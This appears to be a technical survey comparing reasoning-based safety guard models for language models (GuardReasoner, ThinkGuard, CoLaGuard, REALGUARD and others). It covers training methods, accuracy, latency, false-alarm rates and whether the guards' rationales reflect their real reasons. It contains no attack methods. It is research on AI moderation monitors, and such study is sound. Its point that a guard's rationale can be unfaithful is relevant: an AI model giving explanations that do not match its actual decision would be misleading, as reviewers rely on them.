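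GuardReasoner also trained on more than eight times as much data, about 127,500 examples from the training portions of ToxicChat, BeaverTails, WildGuard and Aegis. It led by 4 to 5 points on requests from the three of those datasets that include them in the test. ThinkGuard led by 5.2 points on OpenAI Moderation, which neither guard had trained on, and the two were about level on HarmBench requests. ThinkGuard also came close to YuFeng-XGuard, which was trained on 2.8 million samples.

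ThinkGuard is fast when it gives only a label, which takes 37.5 milliseconds, slightly longer than Llama Guard 3. A critique averages 433 tokens and adds 1,453 milliseconds, so an explained verdict takes almost twice as long as GuardReasoner's. If an operator requested critiques for 1% of messages, the average time per message would be about 52 milliseconds. ThinkGuard would be slower than GuardReasoner on average only if more than about half of messages needed a critique.

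## Does reasoning make guard models more accurate, and at what cost?

Writing out a rationale before the label adds little or no accuracy on the usual safety benchmarks, and it makes a guard model roughly 3 to 40 times slower. It seems to help more when the guard applies a policy unlike the one it was trained on. Some teams have kept part of the benefit with much less slowdown by using rationales only in training or by replacing the written text with latent reasoning, which is extra computation in the model's internal states.

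GuardReasoner generates its rationale before the label. ThinkGuard and YuFeng-XGuard (January 2026) generate an explanation after it. DT-Guard (July 2026) is trained on rationales but does not generate them. CoLaGuard and REALGUARD (both 2026) use latent reasoning.

### GuardReasoner: reasoning before the label

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) appeared in January 2025, a month before ThinkGuard, and most later work on reasoning guards uses it for comparison. Liu, Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4o conversations from four public datasets along with their correct labels. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a rationale in short steps that led to those labels, about 461,000 steps in all.

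In the first stage of training, a Llama model learns to output the rationale and then three labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the assistant refused, and whether the response is harmful. The loss is:

L = −log P(R, Y | I, X, S)

I is the instruction, X is the user's prompt, S is the assistant's response, R is the rationale and Y is the set of labels. The rationale comes before the labels, so the probability of each label depends on the rationale. In ThinkGuard, the critique depends on the label instead.

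The second stage concentrates on examples near the line between safe and unsafe. The model answers each training example several times, with some randomness, and the team keeps the examples that it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. Three more models, each trained on part of the data, supply further examples of this kind. The team then pairs a correct output with an incorrect one and trains the model to prefer the correct one, a method called direct preference optimization:

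L = −α log σ(A − B)

A measures how much more probable the correct output has become since the start of this stage, and B measures the same for the incorrect output. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so the loss falls as A rises above B. The weight α ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and is higher for examples the model got wrong more often.

With 8 billion parameters, the model reached an average F1 of 83.3 after the first stage and 84.0 after the second.

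### CoLaGuard: reasoning in internal states

Sai and colleagues designed CoLaGuard to reason without writing its reasoning out. A language model normally uses its internal state to choose a word, and that word becomes its next input. In one of CoLaGuard's latent steps, the model chooses no word, and most of the next input comes from the internal state itself:

e = 0.6h + 0.4p

Here h is the internal state, and p is an average of the model's representations of the most probable next words, weighted by probability. A language model is trained to take words as input, not its own internal states, so including p makes the input more like those it was trained on. In the 8-billion-parameter version, a small added network then adjusts the result.

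Sai and colleagues trained CoLaGuard on GuardReasoner's data, without the refusal task, in this order:

1. The model learns to write the full rationale and then the labels.
2. The team replaces the first step of every rationale with a latent step, and the model learns to write the remaining steps and the labels.
3. The team replaces one more written step at each stage, until there are six latent steps.
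4. The team deletes whatever text remains in longer rationales, so the labels follow directly after the latent steps.

The loss covers only the remaining text and the labels. Latent steps have no target of their own, so training shapes them only by how well they help the model produce what comes next.

The team also cut latent steps off the finished model and measured the effect. F1 in this table is an average over ten tests of prompts and responses:

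| Guard | Time per message (ms) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 111 | 75.6 |
| CoLaGuard-8B, no latent steps | 236 | 80.9 |
| CoLaGuard-8B, two latent steps | 256 | 82.3 |
| CoLaGuard-8B, four latent steps | 294 | 82.4 |
| CoLaGuard-8B, six latent steps | 342 | 83.8 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 4,408 | 83.8 |

CoLaGuard matched GuardReasoner in about a thirteenth of the time. Sai and colleagues say this GuardReasoner skipped the second training stage, but its scores on individual benchmarks are the ones Liu, Gao and colleagues published for the finished model. If the comparison used the finished model, CoLaGuard matched it without any preference training.

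The rise from 80.9 to 83.8 shows that the finished model uses its latent steps, but it doesn't show that latent reasoning adds 2.9 points. The model had learned to answer after six steps, so removing them tested it under conditions it had not trained for. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained on the same data with labels alone, which Sai and colleagues did not include.

### Does writing a rationale first improve the label?

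To measure what a rationale contributes, a team has to train the same base model with and without it. Liu, Gao and colleagues did this for GuardReasoner. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) at NVIDIA did the same in *Safety Through Reasoning*, as did Na, who developed a small label-only guard called LeanGuard. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) ran a similar test in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, as did Liu, Li and colleagues for REALGUARD. The table gives average F1 in each test. The benchmarks differ, so scores are comparable only within a row.

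| Test | Parameters | Labels only | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Gao and colleagues | 8B | 67.5 | 83.3 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues, safety benchmarks | 8B | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues, custom policies | 8B | 84.5 | 87.8 |
| Na | 1B | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| Islam and colleagues, ordinary loss | 8B | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Liu, Li and colleagues | 1B | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Liu, Li and colleagues | 3B | 83.0 | 82.8 |
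| Liu, Li and colleagues | 8B | 83.0 | 83.6 |

The 16-point gain for GuardReasoner is hard to believe because something seems to have gone wrong with its label-only model. That model's score fell with size, from 74.7 at 1 billion parameters to 67.5 at 8 billion. The 8-billion-parameter version did worse than one trained on WildGuard's data alone, which scored 78.9. When Na trained the same 1-billion-parameter base on the labels in GuardReasoner's dataset, it scored 81.42, almost 7 points more than GuardReasoner's version.

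Na's own test is better controlled. Na trained both models for one pass through the data with the same settings and repeated the training with three random seeds. The model scored 81.35 with rationales and 81.42 without. On T5, an older, smaller model, rationales lowered F1 by 7 points, though Na gives this result less weight because T5 may have particular trouble with long outputs. Na's conclusion also covers models with 3 billion parameters, but the paper has no label-only model of that size.

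ThinkGuard and GuardReasoner both included a label-only control, though GuardReasoner's is a poor one. Na overlooks both when complaining that earlier projects lacked this kind of comparison. Na's experiment also doesn't directly test ThinkGuard, because all the reasoning models Na tested write the rationale before the label.

Islam and colleagues trained on three datasets and tested each model on all three. With the ordinary loss, a simple rationale lowered F1 in all nine combinations. They blame the loss, which weights every token equally, so a long rationale outweighs the few tokens of the label. ThinkGuard's loss has a similar imbalance.

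Islam and colleagues then averaged the loss separately for the rationale, the label and the other parts of the output, and added the averages. The model with rationales then beat the label-only model in seven of the nine combinations, but by only 0.6 points on average. Their full method, ARBITER, led by 1.5 points. It writes the best case that a prompt is safe and the best case that it is unsafe, and then compares them. They did not train a label-only model with the new loss, so some of these gains may come from the loss rather than the reasoning.

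In the REALGUARD team's tests, written rationales helped slightly at two of the three model sizes and hurt slightly at the other. The gains came from detecting refusals. On harmful requests and responses alone, the label-only models did as well or slightly better at all three sizes. But every model in this test started as a finished GuardReasoner, so even the label-only versions had already learned from rationales. The figures also come from single runs.

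### When the policy changes

NVIDIA's tests of custom policies provide the best evidence for writing a rationale before the verdict. Sreedhar and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuard's data, with rationales written by DeepSeek-R1. They gave DeepSeek-R1 the correct labels, checked 100 of its rationales by hand, and then filtered out common faults such as repetition and explicit mentions of the given label.

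The average gain on custom policies was 3.3 points, and nearly all of it came from CoSA, one of the two test sets. Writing a rationale raised F1 from 81.8 to 88.2 on CoSA, but only from 87.1 to 87.6 on the other set, DynaGuard. CoSA's policies can contradict the usual rules, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. DynaGuard includes policies against giving financial or tax advice.

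A plausible explanation is that a label-only guard keeps applying the definition of harm it learned in training, while a guard that writes a rationale has to refer to the policy in its input. This would fit Na's view that ordinary moderation is too simple to benefit from reasoning. Na expects rationales to help with policies that take several steps to apply or require the guard to look something up.

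On the standard safety benchmarks, the gain was only 0.9 points. Scores typically varied by less than 0.5 points across four runs of the same model, but that doesn't include variation from retraining.

Models that wrote one-sentence rationales of about 15 tokens did as well on the safety benchmarks as models that wrote about 300 tokens, with an F1 of 84.1 for both. On custom policies, however, the models with short rationales scored 85.4 and those with long ones scored 87.8.

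### Can a guard benefit from reasoning that it doesn't write?

NVIDIA's team also trained a dual-mode guard, which is the closest outside test of the idea behind ThinkGuard. Half of its training examples had a rationale before the label, and half had only the label. Each example started with a marker indicating its format, and an operator can use the same marker to turn the rationale on or off.

| Model | Safety benchmarks | Custom policies |
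|---|---|---|
| Label-only training | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Dual-mode training, rationale off | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Dual-mode training, rationale on | 84.6 | 86.8 |

Training on rationales added 1.5 points on the safety benchmarks even when the model wrote no rationale itself, and having it write one added nothing more. This supports ThinkGuard's premise that a guard can learn from reasoning and still answer immediately. On custom policies, writing the rationale added another 1.3 points, a gain that a guard would miss if it gave its label first. The test differs from ThinkGuard, though, because the rationales came before the label and only half of the examples had one.

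*DT-Guard* reports the opposite result for a similar mixture. Its average F1 was 84.0 when half of the examples had rationales and 85.6 when none did. Rationales were more useful later in training, when the team used them on examples that the model kept getting wrong. The team then trained the model to prefer correct outputs to incorrect ones. These two stages raised F1 from 86.0 to 87.8, but the team did not test the effect of the rationales separately from that of the extra practice on hard examples.

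REALGUARD tests latent reasoning better than CoLaGuard does because it has a label-only control. Liu, Li and colleagues started with GuardReasoner and replaced its rationales with latent steps, one safety task at a time. After each step, the model estimates whether it has reasoned enough, and it stops after at most six. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 1.6 steps.

REALGUARD beat the label-only models by 1.2 points with 1 billion parameters, 1.4 with 3 billion and 2.1 with 8 billion. It also beat models that received further training on written rationales, by 0.7 to 1.6 points. Gradually introducing the latent steps accounted for 0.4 to 1.1 points. The latent steps added almost no time. The 8-billion-parameter model took 57 ms per message, compared with 68 ms for the label-only version.

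*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, October 2026) turned ARBITER into a latent-reasoning guard called LR-Guard, which processes 32 latent tokens in one pass instead of one after another. LR-Guard scored higher than ARBITER in six of nine combinations of training and test data, and was 19 times faster when handling one message at a time.

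### What written reasoning costs

GuardReasoner-8B writes about 260 to 290 tokens per message, but the time this takes depends heavily on the set-up. It took 4,408 ms per message in CoLaGuard's test and 792 ms in REALGUARD's, which processed eight messages at once. Liu, Gao and colleagues used software that processes many messages in parallel and measured 36 ms, compared with 14 ms for their label-only model. The 36 ms figure mainly reflects how many messages a server can handle, and a single user would probably wait longer for a verdict.

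In these tests, the slowdown ranged from 2.6 times, compared with GuardReasoner's label-only model, to 40 times, compared with Llama Guard 3 in CoLaGuard's test. Training also takes more compute. The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner needed about 31 GPU-hours for its two stages, while the label-only model needed 21.

Na argues that a guard doesn't need to be a large language model. LeanGuard is a 395-million-parameter encoder, a model that reads the whole text in one pass and classifies it without generating words. It used about a hundredth of the computation of the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner and averaged 82.9 over three training runs, against GuardReasoner's 82.05. Because the two models differ in design and pretraining, Na presents the result only as evidence that a small classifier can be good enough, not that rationales are harmful.

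### Catching harm with few false alarms

A guard with a high average F1 can still wrongly flag too many messages for a large service. If users send a million harmless messages a day, a false positive rate of 1% means 10,000 are wrongly flagged. An operator may therefore set the threshold so that the guard flags no more than 1% of harmless messages, and then measure what share of harmful messages it still catches.

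At that setting, Na found that LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful messages, while a reasoning guard caught only 10.1%. The reasoning guard's scores were nearly all close to 0 or 1. Once a model has written an argument that a message is harmful, it probably gives that label a score near 1, even when the argument is wrong. Its false flags then score about the same as its correct ones, so no threshold can separate them.

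Na links this to *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini et al., 2025), which reports that reasoning improves accuracy but can lower recall at critical thresholds. Na's figures alone can't show that the rationale is the cause, because Na compares an encoder with a much larger language model. A label-only version of the same language model would have been a better comparison. ThinkGuard may avoid the problem because it calculates the probability of its label before it writes anything.

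### Do rationales give the real reason for a label?

A guard model's rationale can sound convincing without being the reason for its label. ThinkGuard writes its critique after the label, so the critique can't affect that label and can at best accurately describe what produced it. A rationale written before the label could affect it, but the label may already be determined by the time the model starts writing the rationale.

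Na believes this is what usually happens. When Na had a reasoning guard write new rationales for the same messages, the majority verdict changed for only 5.08% of them. Na also trained a simple classifier to predict the verdict from the guard's internal states at the end of a rationale, and applied it to earlier points. The classifier's confidence that the message was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end.

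These results fit Na's explanation but don't prove it. Even if the rationale determined the label, the label would stay the same whenever each new rationale reached the same conclusion. A more direct test would be to change the content of a rationale and check whether the label changes to match, but Na does not report one.

A plausible explanation may have little to do with the guard's decision. In REALGUARD, a separate model with 1 billion parameters writes explanations on request, using the conversation and the guard's latent states. An AI judge found 87.7% of the explanations for the 8-billion-parameter guard acceptable, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed with the judge. When the explaining model had only the conversation, 83.8% were still acceptable, so most of the explanations' apparent quality came from the conversation.

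Liu, Li and colleagues say that useful explanations are not necessarily faithful, and they give an example of a bad explanation. A user asks whether "digoxen" is fatal, apparently meaning the heart drug digoxin, and the assistant says it is not. The guard wrongly labels this answer harmless, and its explanation describes the answer as factual.

ARBITER's explanations are easier to check because they list the words that made a prompt unsafe. Islam and colleagues tested whether its verdicts depended on those words and report that they did. They also note that developers of reasoning guards generally don't test whether the guards' explanations are faithful.

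An explanation may still help a reviewer. Liu, Gao and colleagues showed three people GuardReasoner's explanations and asked them to reconsider cases where it disagreed with a benchmark's label. With the corrected labels, GuardReasoner's F1 on requests rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while GPT-4o's with a chain of thought rose from 78.0 to 81.3. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but the method favours GuardReasoner, because the reviewers reconsidered only the labels it disagreed with and read its explanations as they did so.

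Na also accepts that a readable rationale is useful for audits even if it doesn't change the verdict. Na suggests using a label-only guard for every message and generating an explanation only when someone asks for one, much as an operator can already do with ThinkGuard.
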